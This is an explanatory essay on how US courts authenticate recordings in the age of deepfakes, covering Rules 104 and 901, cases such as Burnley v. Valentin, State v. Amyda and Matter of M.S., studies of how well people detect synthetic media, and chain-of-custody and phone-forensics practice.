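# Court procedure and technical provenance as ways to authenticate evidence in the AI era

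## What a court asks of a recording, and what synthetic media changes

Authentication is the step at which a party shows a court that an item of evidence, such as a contract, a bag of drugs or a sound recording, is what the party claims it is. Lawyers call the party offering the item the proponent and the party resisting it the opponent. Sound recordings used to be fairly easy to authenticate because few people could produce a convincing recording of words that nobody had spoken. Generative AI, software that makes new images, sound, video or text from patterns in existing material, now lets almost anyone do this. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording that someone makes or alters with such software and passes off as genuine.

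In a hypothetical case, a wife asks a judge for a protective order, which would bar her husband from coming near her. She plays a voice message in which a man seems to threaten her. The husband agrees that the voice sounds like his but denies saying the words.

The ABA Journal's *Judge discusses dangers of deepfakes at ABA Techshow* (2025) reported that Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge and former domestic violence prosecutor, played lawyers a fake threat in his own voice. Schlegel added that an angry spouse could also have AI write the script, including the names of the children and pets. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, told Fortune (2024) that for free or for a few dollars a month, online services could clone a voice from thirty seconds of audio, which might come from a voicemail. According to the UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, some judges have already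 acknowledged that deepfakes are reaching family courts.

### Authentic as what?

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), printed in the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the proponent's claim about the item is true. Authenticity therefore depends on the claim. If the wife offers the message as her husband's threat, she needs evidence that he spoke it. If a prosecutor later charges her with faking it and offers the same file as the clone she made, the prosecutor can authenticate it as a fake with evidence that she made it.

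Prosecutors in child exploitation cases sometimes offer images as evidence and say that AI generated them. At a May 2026 meeting of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, a Justice Department lawyer worried that defendants might attack such images as inauthentic. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, replied that there is no deepfake problem when nobody claims the image is something it is not.

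Judge Furman (2026), the committee's chair, therefore separates acknowledged AI output from deepfakes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Acknowledged output includes a program's assessment of how similar two artworks are, or a facial recognition match. In the voice message case, it might be a score for how closely the voice resembles known recordings of the husband. Everyone knows that a machine produced the score, and the dispute is over whether the machine is reliable, much as with an expert witness. A deepfake, such as a threat in a cloned voice, raises the question of authenticity, and most of the problems that synthetic media cause for recordings are of this kind. Both questions can arise in one hearing. If the husband runs the message through a detector, software that estimates from the content alone whether a file is synthetic, the result is itself acknowledged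 AI output, and the wife can challenge its reliability.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The federal rules' drafters treated authentication as a special aspect of relevance. Their notes, reproduced in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2021), give the example of a letter that appears to come from Y. The letter is not evidence that Y admitted something unless Y wrote or authorized it. The same reasoning applies to the wife's message, since a threat in a stranger's voice or a synthetic one is not evidence about her husband.

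Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible and may consider inadmissible material unless it is privileged. Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on whether some fact is true, and the drafters put authenticity in this category. On these questions, the judge only screens the evidence, and the jury decides. The drafters wrote that if judges settled such questions alone, the jury's role as finder of fact would be "greatly restricted and in some cases virtually destroyed."

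In a jury trial, the proponent first presents a foundation, meaning evidence of what the message is and where it came from. *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Capra, 2024) explains that the foundation must itself be admissible because the jury will have to rely on it. The judge admits the message if a reasonable jury could find from the foundation that the husband spoke the words, and otherwise excludes it. If the message is admitted, the jurors hear it along with any evidence the husband has against it, and decide for themselves. Rule 104(e) preserves his right to challenge the message's weight after the judge admits it.

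Protective-order hearings, however, normally take place in state courts, before a judge without a jury. State rules are often close to the federal ones. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions* (2014) has the same wording on both points, and Berman (2026) notes in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* that Maryland's version of Rule 104(b) is similar. But in these hearings the same judge decides whether to admit the message and then whether to believe it, so a mistake at the first stage is easier to correct at the second. Separating these decisions matters far more if prosecutors charge the husband over the same message and a jury hears it.

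### How one message can pass one standard and fail the other

Two Supreme Court decisions set the standards of proof under Rule 104. *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) held that a judge deciding a fact under Rule 104(a) must find it more likely than not, which is the preponderance standard. *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) held that under Rule 104(b) the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. This sufficiency standard applies to recordings under Rule 901(a), so the judge does not have to be personally convinced that a recording is authentic.

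Suppose the wife testifies that she has been married to this man for nine years, knows his voice, and found the message on her phone one morning. Rule 901(b) lists recognition by someone who has heard the voice before as an example of adequate proof. The husband then produces phone company records that show no call from his number that night, and a receipt showing that someone charged a voice-cloning service to his wife's card. After weighing all the evidence, the judge puts the chance that he left the message at forty percent.

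Under the sufficiency standard, the judge admits the message. A reasonable jury could believe the wife, and could suppose that the husband borrowed a phone and that somebody else used the card. The judge does not choose between the two witnesses at this stage. Under the preponderance standard, the judge excludes the same message because the judge's estimate of forty percent is below fifty. In general, the preponderance standard excludes a recording whenever the judge's own estimate is at or below one half, while the sufficiency standard excludes it only when every reasonable estimate is at or below one half.

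A federal court in eastern Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. The committee is holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c), which would require the preponderance standard once an opponent has shown some evidence of AI fabrication. One reason, according to the draft's explanatory note, is that a person with knowledge of a recording "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake. This applies directly to the wife, who could be entirely honest. A relative with a grudge against her husband could have made the clone and sent it to her, and cross-examining her about her sincerity would not reveal that.

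### Why a low bar was tolerable

Capra calls the sufficiency standard mild and gives the usual defense of it. If jurors decide that an item is inauthentic, they will disregard it, and it will do no real damage. The judge screens items to spare the jury from wasting time on those that clearly are not what the proponent claims.

That defense depends on jurors being able to tell real recordings from fake ones. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, makes this explicit. It would write the preponderance standard into the text of Rule 104(a) and drop the concept of "conditional relevance" from Rule 104(b), while leaving the lenient "could reasonably find" test unchanged. Neither change could take effect before December 2028. According to the accompanying note, a lower standard ordinarily suits questions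 that the jury is as well placed as the court to decide, with little risk of being misled, and Rule 901 is among the examples. Yet the note to draft Rule 901(c), from the same committee in the same year, justifies a higher standard partly on the ground that jurors now find deepfakes harder to detect. The two notes are compatible, since one concerns recordings in general and the other concerns recordings under a supported challenge. But the premise about jurors weakens as voice cloning improves. Judges can't hear the difference any better than jurors can, though they can consider a wider range of material and demand more proof.

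The original drafters were writing before synthetic media. Rule 902, the companion to Rule 901, lists items that need no outside proof of authenticity, and in the notes in the United States Code the drafters explained why they trusted each one. For documents under an official seal, "forgery is a crime and detection is fairly easy and certain." They thought the likelihood of a forged newspaper "slight indeed." A public document with a signature but no seal is easier to forge, so they required a certificate from a second officer who has a seal. They also recorded a complaint that the older, stricter common law practice took a great deal of time and money to prove genuine writings and only slightly hindered forgers.

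This was a sensible arrangement when convincingly faking a particular man's voice required a good mimic or a skilled sound editor. Voice cloning removes the need for skill and most of the expense. Forgers can still be prosecuted, which one committee member at the May 2026 meeting considered a significant disincentive, and it probably is for many litigants. But the drafters relied on forgery being both criminal and easy to detect, and the threat of prosecution deters much less when forgery is hard to detect.

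### Admitting a fake, discounting the real thing

A court could accept the wife's message when it is fake, and an innocent man would lose access to his home and perhaps his children. It could also exclude or disbelieve the message when it is genuine, which would send a woman in danger home without protection.

Courts have faced both risks. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a judge dismissed the lawsuit because of alleged deepfake video testimony and then refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. A New York appeals court excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake. According to the committee's minutes, a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making proponents prove in every case that their evidence was not fake.

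A stricter test for admission keeps out more fakes but also tends to keep out more genuine recordings. Suppose people offer 1,000 voice messages as evidence, of which 20 are fake. A court that accepts the recipient's word admits all 1,000. A stricter court requires the original phone and the phone company's records. Suppose 90 percent of the fakes fail this test, and 10 percent of the genuine messages also fail because people replace phones and companies delete records. The stricter court then keeps out 18 fakes and 98 genuine messages, more than five genuine messages for every fake. If 300 of the 1,000 were fake, the same test would keep out 270 fakes and 70 genuine messages, which looks like a much better tradeoff.

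How strict courts should be depends on how common fakes are, and nobody has a good estimate. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, but that count leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. The right level of strictness also depends on how accurate the test is. A check that forgers usually fail and honest people nearly always pass would let courts admit fewer fakes and exclude fewer genuine recordings, which is the main attraction of better proof of origin.

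The second error has another cause. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake, now that everyone knows fakes exist. If the husband did leave the message, he can gain this advantage just by saying that AI made it. The Brennan Center gives two courtroom examples. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, a defendant in the January 6 Capitol riot prosecutions, claimed that the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked, and Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks on self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defense attorneys have begun to invoke a "deepfake defense."

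The size of the liar's dividend in court remains unclear. The best evidence comes from politics. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested what happens when politicians falsely dismiss reports of their own scandals as misinformation. When the report was in text, the denials won back support and helped the politician more than silence or an apology did. They largely failed against video. That is mildly reassuring, although the study tested voters rather than jurors under instruction, and people may trust video less now than they did in 2023.

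Judges also have ways of limiting the tactic. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019) a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily one can fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to any message in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021) a New York federal court set aside a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured." Both rulings deal with groundless general suspicion, not with a husband who brings even modest evidence of cloning. The more proof a court demands of every recording, the more he gains by raising the doubt. Capra warns that blanket claims of forgery could force courts to hold an authenticity hearing for nearly every video.

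### Provenance, and three questions that people run together

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since. A court can get procedural provenance from people and legal process: the wife's testimony, a log of who has held the phone, an examiner's inspection of it, and the records the husband has to hand over. Technical provenance is data made with the file or attached to it, mainly a signed record of its origin and edits (a content credential) or a signal hidden in the sound (a watermark). Capra describes tools that put an electronic seal on a video during recording, and thinks they appear to answer a deepfake claim. But the tools have to be running at the time, so they can't help with a clip that somebody later finds online or an ordinary voicemail that was never sealed.

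A court can use either kind of provenance to answer some questions about a recording but not others. Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one of the following three questions as an answer to all of them.

A hash can show that the copy of a recording in court matches the copy an examiner took from the wife's phone. It is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Matching hashes don't show that the recording is genuine, because a fake that nobody has altered since its creation would also pass this test.

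To establish where the message came from, the court asks which device, account or software produced it and who was using it. Phone company records might show that the call came from the husband's phone, but not that he was holding it, or that the microphone picked up a living person rather than a loudspeaker playing a cloned voice. If it picked up a loudspeaker, the phone made a genuine recording of a fake voice, and every record of the call would still be accurate.

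The court must decide whether the event happened, which here means whether the husband threatened his wife. Even if he spoke every word on the recording, he might have been reading from a script, or quoting somebody else's threat in a longer message that someone has cut short. He may also have made the threat even if the file is not the original recording. Suppose the wife has lost the original and has only a copy that her sister made by holding a second phone up to the speaker. The copy's metadata (the stored details of device, time and software) would describe the sister's phone.

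## Witnesses, cross-examination and surrounding circumstances

The oldest way to authenticate a recording is to call a witness. Under Federal Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that an item is what the proponent claims. This requires no equipment or expert, so it suits people like the wife, who has a voice message and perhaps not much money. How much the testimony proves depends on what the witness knows.

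### What a witness can vouch for

Someone who stood beside the husband while he spoke could say whether the recording matches what they heard. The wife knows only what happened from when she found the message on her phone. She can swear to the date, say that she has not edited the message, and confirm that the copy in court sounds like the one she found, but that does not establish who spoke.

The Iowa Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *State v. Manning* (2025), which involved a police body camera recording of an assault. According to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court held that the officer's testimony alone could not authenticate the recording, and that the victim's later testimony could authenticate it only up to "the second hit to the ground."

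The wife connects the message to her husband by giving her opinion that the voice is his. Legally, she needs little more than to have heard him speak before. In *United States v. Khalilian*, the defense tried to exclude a recording of threats, arguing that someone could have deepfaked it. The prosecution proposed having a witness who knew the defendant's voice listen to it. "That's probably enough to get it in," the judge replied, according to Audrey Mitchell, who wrote about the case as a law student.

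The wife can also point to the message's contents. Rule 901(b)(4) lets a proponent authenticate an item by its contents, appearance and other distinctive characteristics, taken together with the circumstances. Lawyers call this circumstantial authentication. For example, the speaker might mention a quarrel from the night before or use the husband's private nickname for her mother. Such details make it unlikely that a stranger faked the message, but they don't rule out the wife, because she knows about the quarrel and the nickname too.

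The husband's lawyer then cross-examines her, asking who else knows the passcode to her phone, why she waited three weeks before telling anyone, and whether she paid for a voice-cloning service. The husband can also take the stand and deny the call, and her lawyer can cross-examine him.

### A familiar voice in *Burnley v. Valentin*

A federal magistrate judge in Virginia heard a voice-cloning claim of this kind in March 2026. (This is probably the Virginia ruling that the federal committee's minutes describe as involving a video, but the recording was audio.) John Burnley had accused his neighbors and the police of harassment, and then settled. In his settlement with Jeffrey Walburn, one of the neighbors, he agreed not to contact Walburn's employers about him. In June 2024 a man calling himself Tyrone Jackson phoned Walburn's new employer. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Contract*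 (2026), the caller gave Walburn's home address and accused him of stealing from the company and selling drugs. Walburn said the caller was Burnley. Burnley said it was either somebody else or an AI clone of his voice.

*Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. A manager swore that the company had recorded the call in the ordinary course of business and that the court had an exact duplicate. Walburn swore that he recognized the voice. At the hearing, he turned out to be relying on "two or three conversations" from four or five years earlier and on sometimes hearing Burnley outside. When Burnley asked him on cross-examination how he had recognized the caller, Walburn answered "I have ears" and "I can hear."

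That is a thin basis for recognizing anyone, as the cross-examination showed. Walburn still won. Besides Walburn's recognition of the voice, the judge gave two reasons for concluding that Burnley was the caller. Burnley had declined an opportunity to deny under oath that the voice was his. He had also sworn in an earlier affidavit that he contacted Walburn's previous employer, FedEx, in 2023 and made nearly identical accusations about drugs. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026) lists further circumstances in Walburn's favor. One of Burnley's former neighbors was named Tyrone Jackson, and the caller knew where Walburn parked his work truck.

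In a memo in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Capra describes the case as one about voice recognition alone and objects that deepfakes can fool people who know a voice. He is right about the recognition testimony. Walburn testified that the caller "sounds exactly like him," but a good clone would too, so this testimony could not help the judge decide whether the caller was Burnley or a clone of his voice.

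Some of the other evidence could help show whether Burnley made the call. The FedEx affidavit makes it more likely that he would place such a call. His silence is also some evidence against him, since denying the call under oath would carry little risk unless he had made it, in which case he could face a perjury charge. (In a criminal trial, the jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him.) The recording came from the employer, not from Walburn, so a forger trying to frame Burnley would have had to phone the company and keep up a cloned voice during the call. That is possible, but more elaborate than making a sound file at home. The work truck is weaker evidence, because Walburn also knew where he parked it.

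### Matching details in *State v. Amyda*

In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, reports that she recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the hand of the defendant, Max Amyda. Nobody could say who had made the recording or on what device. Police never found the device and could not establish the file's history. Amyda argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had either seen the events or could explain how someone recorded them. He also invoked the best-evidence rule, under which a court can refuse a copy if there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity.

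The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction on October 9, 2026, in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, according to the law firm Nyemaster Goode. The court held that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a video under Iowa's version of Rule 901 and that the woman's detailed testimony was sufficient. On the best-evidence point, Amyda's lawyer had cited well-publicized deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that convincing fakes are a growing risk but held that speculation about them does not raise a genuine question.

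The woman had been asleep, so her testimony covered the setting and the people but not whether the abuse happened as the video showed it. A North Carolina appeals court accepted similar testimony in January 2026 in *State v. Leggett*, where a man had drugged his wife and filmed himself assaulting her. NC Criminal Law's *Case summaries* (2026) notes that the wife recognized herself and her husband's anatomy, and that she had found the videos in his email account. The prosecution in *Amyda* had no such evidence of location. It is useful because a forger would have needed access to the husband's account.

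### Why New York's highest court rejected matching details

Around the beginning of 2022, FBI agents searched the computer of a man in Syracuse, whom the court calls B.W. He told an agent that in 2019 he had hacked into a stranger's home security camera and saved some of the footage. Three clips appeared to show a man, D.K., sexually abusing his girlfriend's 14-year-old daughter in the family's living room. Erie County asked the Family Court to find that D.K. had abused the girl and that her mother had failed to protect her. Neither adult testified, and the girl had denied the abuse in a tearful interview. The clips were the county's only evidence of the abuse.

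To authenticate the clips, the county called the FBI agent, who explained how he had found them, and a state police investigator, who said the living room matched the one in the clips. Investigators had also found objects in the home that matched objects in the clips, and the mother had identified both people from screenshots. The Family Court admitted the clips. In February 2026 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed by four votes to three.

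Chief Judge Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 case about a grocery store robbery. The store owner had given police the surveillance tape within two weeks, and an officer testified that it matched the store's layout, but the court still found the foundation inadequate. Wilson thought the county's foundation was worse because B.W. never testified, had picked the clips out of a much longer feed, and was facing prosecution, and because about two and a half years had passed before the FBI found the clips.

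Wilson also argued that deepfakes have made matching details less persuasive. He wrote that most fabricated videos start from real images of real places and people, and that the forger changes only the part that matters. One would therefore expect a good fake to show a real couch in a real living room. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about current image generators in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. Some take up to fourteen reference pictures and keep people consistent across images, and some search the web for accurate landmarks and weather. An accurate background can make a false event harder to spot.

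The dissenting judges, Troutman and Singas, replied that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the Family Court. D.K.'s lawyer had objected to the gap in the chain of custody and argued that the county could not show that the clips were unaltered. The mother's lawyer had agreed and suggested that someone might have altered them heavily. Troutman asked how a proponent could answer an unsupported claim of fakery if circumstantial evidence was not enough. D.K. was not going to authenticate clips of his own crimes, and New York law does not require children to testify in these cases.

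Singas argued that to forge the clips, B.W. would have had to work several corroborated details into convincing video and sound about a family he did not know. Police found objects from the clips in D.K.'s bedroom, which had a fingerprint lock and no camera. In one clip the girl rubs her arm and D.K. asks whether that is where she got her shot, and medical evidence showed that she had received two vaccinations shortly before the date stamped on the clip. Singas also argued that no software available in 2022 could have produced such a forgery. The tools of the time could swap a face in real footage, but the best systems for generating video from scratch produced tiny, low-resolution clips. Wilson answered that realistic manipulation tools had been widely available since 2017, and that the question was irrelevant because the county had the burden of showing that the clips were reliable.

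A matching detail supports authenticity to the extent that it would be more likely in a genuine recording than in a fake. The couch would certainly appear in a genuine clip from that living room and almost certainly in a fake built from the same camera's footage, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about one, and the couch is almost no evidence of whether the abuse happened. Wilson is right about the furniture, but he treats the objects from the bedroom in much the same way, although they are better evidence. Suppose a forger working from living-room footage had only a one in twenty chance of including objects that police would later find behind a locked door. The ratio is then twenty, and a judge who began at even odds should end up about 95 percent confident that the clips are genuine.

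The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and there are reasons to raise it. B.W. said he had watched a lot of footage, and the objects might have appeared in it. It also matters how distinctive they were, because common products could match by coincidence. The judges describe them differently. Wilson mentions items "of the kind depicted," Troutman calls them indistinguishable from those in the clips, and Singas calls them the exact ones. Even so, the locked room and the vaccinations together seem like strong evidence, and a judge applying the federal sufficiency standard would probably have admitted the clips. Singas also has the better argument about what was technically possible in 2022, though that argument won't be available for recordings from 2026.

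The majority is more convincing when it criticizes the county's preparation. The county's lawyer asked the FBI agent whether he had noticed any sign of tampering with the footage, and he said no. Nobody asked whether he had looked for tampering, what tools he had used, or whether he was trained to find it. The county apparently did not try to get even an affidavit from B.W., who had talked freely to the FBI without a cooperation agreement. Clips that one person has selected from days of footage can also mislead without any AI. It is too late to repair these omissions, because the Family Court had the videos destroyed in August 2024 while the mother was seeking leave to appeal.

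Wilson presented the decision as a routine application of *Patterson*, adding that circumstantial evidence can still be relevant and that someone could have authenticated these clips. The dissenters thought *Patterson* had dealt with the tape only in passing. Dollinger (2026), a retired New York judge, wrote in *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York* that the court "appears to have charted a new rule." The decision is hard to reconcile with *Amyda*, where the Iowa prosecutors knew less about where their video came from than Erie County did and relied on the same kind of matching details. However, the Iowa prosecutors had a witness who was in the video and could explain in person what she recognized, whereas no one from the household testified in New York.

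### How well people tell real recordings from synthetic ones

Judges in several of these cases also relied on their own viewing of the footage. The Iowa appeals court, which ruled on *Amyda* before the state's Supreme Court did, said that nothing about the video gave "even the slightest hint" of artificial creation. New York's Family Court saw no sign of tampering in the clips. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a casino claimed that footage had been deepfaked to show him saying things he had not said. A federal court in Nevada reviewed the footage and found no evidence of alteration. It also had a sworn declaration from a police systems administrator and a report from a forensic analyst, which were probably better evidence than its own viewing.

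Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this kind of judgment. They asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. Legal training did not help.

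Participants tended to accept synthetic audio and images as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. A court could therefore believe a cloned voice message or disbelieve a real doorbell video. In the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, politicians' false denials largely failed against video, but the distrust of genuine video found here is worrying. Although the two studies measured different things, people who already suspect genuine videos should be easier to persuade that a particular one is fake.

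The result for audio matters most to the wife and her husband. If the test had equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, accuracy at chance means that listeners accepted both at the same rate. If that rate was 70 percent, then in the earlier example of 1,000 voice messages, 20 of them fake, listeners would believe 14 of the fakes and 686 of the genuine messages. Fakes would make up 2 percent of the messages they believed, the same share as before anyone listened. The sufficiency standard relies on jurors to disregard fakes, but here their decision would carry no information about whether a message was genuine unless they had other evidence.

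I would not conclude from this that courts should toss a coin, which would technically have beaten the participants.

 

The test spread 28 items over four media, so each medium had only about seven if the split was even. The large number of participants makes the averages precise for those items, but another set of seven videos might have given a different result. A score below chance may just mean that some of the genuine items looked odd. The safer conclusion is that people are unreliable at this task and don't know when they are wrong. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test lowered their confidence, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done.

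Older research supports this. In a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid, cited by Wu and colleagues, people were near chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy.

These experiments did not test whether a wife can recognize a clone of her husband. The closest evidence is a 2023 study by Andrew Lewis and colleagues, which Wilson cites in a footnote. It found that familiarity with an actor did not make people better at spotting a deepfake video of that actor. Nine years of marriage might help more than watching someone's films, particularly if the clone gets the husband's phrasing wrong, but a forger who knows the couple can get it right.

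People can catch bad fakes. In *Mendones* the judge compared the suspect videos with another video of the same witness and noticed a monotone voice, odd word choices and mouth movements that did not fit the words. Capra calls the fake "one of the worst deepfakes ever." The judge also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to examine them.

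### What cross-examination can and cannot test

Cross-examination works best against a witness who is lying. If the wife cloned her husband's voice herself, she has to explain the receipt from the voice-cloning service, keep her dates consistent and account for phone company records that show no call. Her husband's lawyer can ask about her motive, who had access to recordings of his voice, and whether she had the time and skill to make a fake. She may contradict herself, and she risks prosecution for perjury.

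Those questions won't expose the fake if her brother made the clone and left it on her voicemail from a borrowed phone. She has no motive to hide and no receipt to explain, and the harder the lawyer attacks her honesty, the more credible she looks. Ed Cheng, a law professor, argues that trust in recordings will have to come from the witness who presents them, but this witness is honest and still wrong about whose voice is on the recording.

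A fake recording can also fool many people at once. National Law Review's *Synthetic Media Creates New Authenticity Concerns for Legal Evidence* (2025) describes a viral recording of a high school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school's athletic director had faked it, and it took two forensic analysts to settle whether it was real. Testimony from ten colleagues who recognized the principal's voice would have been worth little more than testimony from one, because the same clone would have fooled them all for the same reason.

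A lawyer can still get somewhere with an honest witness by asking how the recording reached her instead of whether she is sure. Judges can do this too. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have produced a bench card, a short checklist for use in the courtroom, for evidence that a judge suspects is computer-generated. A Law360 article in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes its questions as aimed at establishing a chain of custody and finding out whether anything corroborates the item. In the wife's case, questions along those lines might be:

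- **Origin:** Did the message arrive through the phone company's voicemail system, or did someone send her an audio file? If someone sent it, who, and where did that person get it?
- **Access:** Who else could unlock the phone or log in to the voicemail account?
- **Alteration:** Is this the whole message? Who copied it for court, and does the original still exist?
- **Corroboration:** Do phone records show a call at that time? Did the husband send texts that fit the threat, or say anything similar to someone else?

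The wife can answer these questions even if she is bad at recognizing voices, and "I don't know" is a useful answer. If she says her brother forwarded the message as a file, the judge learns that she can't vouch for its origin and that her brother should testify next. If she says it came through her voicemail, the phone and the company's records can show whether she is right.

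## Chain of custody, device examination and disclosure

If the wife says that the message came through her voicemail, someone has to collect the data from her phone and the phone companies' records without altering them, and the husband's side has to be able to check the results. Courts handle the collection through a chain of custody, a record of who held each item, when, and what they did to it. The husband's side can check the results through disclosure, which American lawyers usually call discovery and which lets each party make the other hand over relevant material before trial.

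### From the phone to the courtroom

Police can seize a phone with a warrant or take it with the owner's consent. In a civil case, the wife would normally give hers to an examiner working for her lawyer. Whoever takes the phone writes down its model, serial number and condition, the time, and who handed it over. They also cut it off from the network by turning on airplane mode or putting it in a bag that blocks radio signals. Otherwise new data could overwrite old data, and anyone with the account password might be able to erase the phone remotely.

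The examiner then makes a copy and works on that. For a computer's hard drive, the copy is usually a forensic image, which reproduces every bit on the drive, including the remains of deleted files. A write blocker between the drive and the examiner's computer lets the computer read the drive but not write to it. Phones are harder to copy because they encrypt their storage, so the examiner normally has to extract the data while the phone is running and still writing to its own logs. A full file system extraction is usually the most useful because it includes databases and logs that the user never sees. A quicker extraction may contain only what ordinary backup software can read.

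Next, the examiner computes a hash of the copy and enters it in the log. A common choice is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a value of 256 bits, normally written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the value. The chance that two different files share a value by accident is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>. Everyone who later takes the copy signs for it, and before the hearing an examiner for either side can compute the hash again and compare. (Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify the match in writing instead of testifying.)

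Judges commonly treat a gap in the chain of custody as a reason to give evidence less weight rather than exclude it. Delfino notes in *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence* that the "silent witness" theory relaxes the custody requirements for video. Under that theory, a court can admit footage that no eyewitness vouches for if the proponent shows that the recording process was reliable. Many courts may still want proof that nobody altered the footage, and an expert who finds a problem in the metadata can challenge it.

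### What a matching hash proves

Say the wife finds the message on March 3, gives her phone to an examiner on March 24, and goes to court on April 14. If the hash from March 24 matches the one from April 14, the examiner's copy did not change between those dates. The match does not show whether someone put a cloned message on the phone in the three weeks before the examiner received it.

The match is also only as trustworthy as the record of the earlier hash. A dishonest examiner could replace the copy and then write a new hash in the log. The simple remedy is to send the hash to the other side on the first day, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed.

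A hash mismatch does not necessarily mean that someone tampered with the evidence. A chat app may compress a voice message when sending it, and converting the message to another format changes nearly every bit of the file but not the words spoken. Two extractions from the same phone will also normally have different hashes, because the phone's logs change between them. Examiners therefore also hash individual files, such as the voicemail's audio file, which should have the same hash in both extractions.

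### Examining the phone

To learn about the period before March 24, an examiner has to look at the data surrounding the message. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner, argued for examining the device rather than just the file in a February 2026 Forbes article, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted in its agenda book. On a phone, a genuine photo is stored among thousands of others with consistent metadata, and the operating system records when a file appeared and which app created it. If a screenshot of a threatening message has no matching entry in the message database, the notifications or the backups, someone probably fabricated it.

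Daniel calls this the only consistently reliable way to show that a seriously disputed image or video is genuine. Daniel examines devices for a living, so the claim should be discounted somewhat. But the reasoning is sound, because a forger who can easily make one file may find it much harder to make everything around it match.

For the wife's voicemail, an examiner would look for these records:

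| Record | What it should show if the message is genuine | What a gap might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's phone company | An outgoing call to his wife that night, at least as long as the message | He used another phone or a calling app, or someone faked his number |
| Wife's phone company | An incoming call that went to voicemail | The audio did not arrive as a voicemail |
| Voicemail database on her phone | An entry with his number, the time and the length, linked to the audio file | Someone copied the audio onto the phone, or she deleted the entry |
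| Neighboring voicemails | The same audio format, and an entry number that fits the sequence | Someone inserted the message later, or exported and re-saved it |
| Notification and usage logs | A missed-call alert, and a record of her opening the message | Often nothing, since phones may delete these logs within weeks |
| Backups | No message in backups from before that night, and the message in later ones | Someone added it after the date she gave, or the backup left out voicemails |
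| Husband's phone | The call in his call log | He deleted the entry or never made the call |

The two phone companies' records matter most. A forger can fake the husband's caller ID, call the wife, and play a cloned voice into her real voicemail. An examination of her phone would then find nothing wrong, and her phone company would have a record of an incoming call from her husband's number, but his phone company would have no record of an outgoing call.

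If the forger borrowed the husband's phone, even that record would match, and it would then matter where the husband was. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) recommends that examiners prove the account, the device and the driver separately, and check them against physical evidence and independent records. For example, if the husband's car connected to his phone that evening, the car might contain a record of a hands-free call.

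How much a missing record proves depends on how often such records survive. Suppose phone companies still have the record of a genuine call 95 percent of the time. A call that never happened leaves no record, so a missing record is twenty times as likely if the call never happened as if it did. That makes it as strong as the evidence of the bedroom objects in the New York example, assuming the husband would have used his own phone. But if a usage log survives three weeks only one time in ten, its absence should raise the judge's estimate that the event never happened from 50 percent to only 53 percent. Gaps with a common cause shouldn't count separately, since one factory reset can remove every record on the phone.

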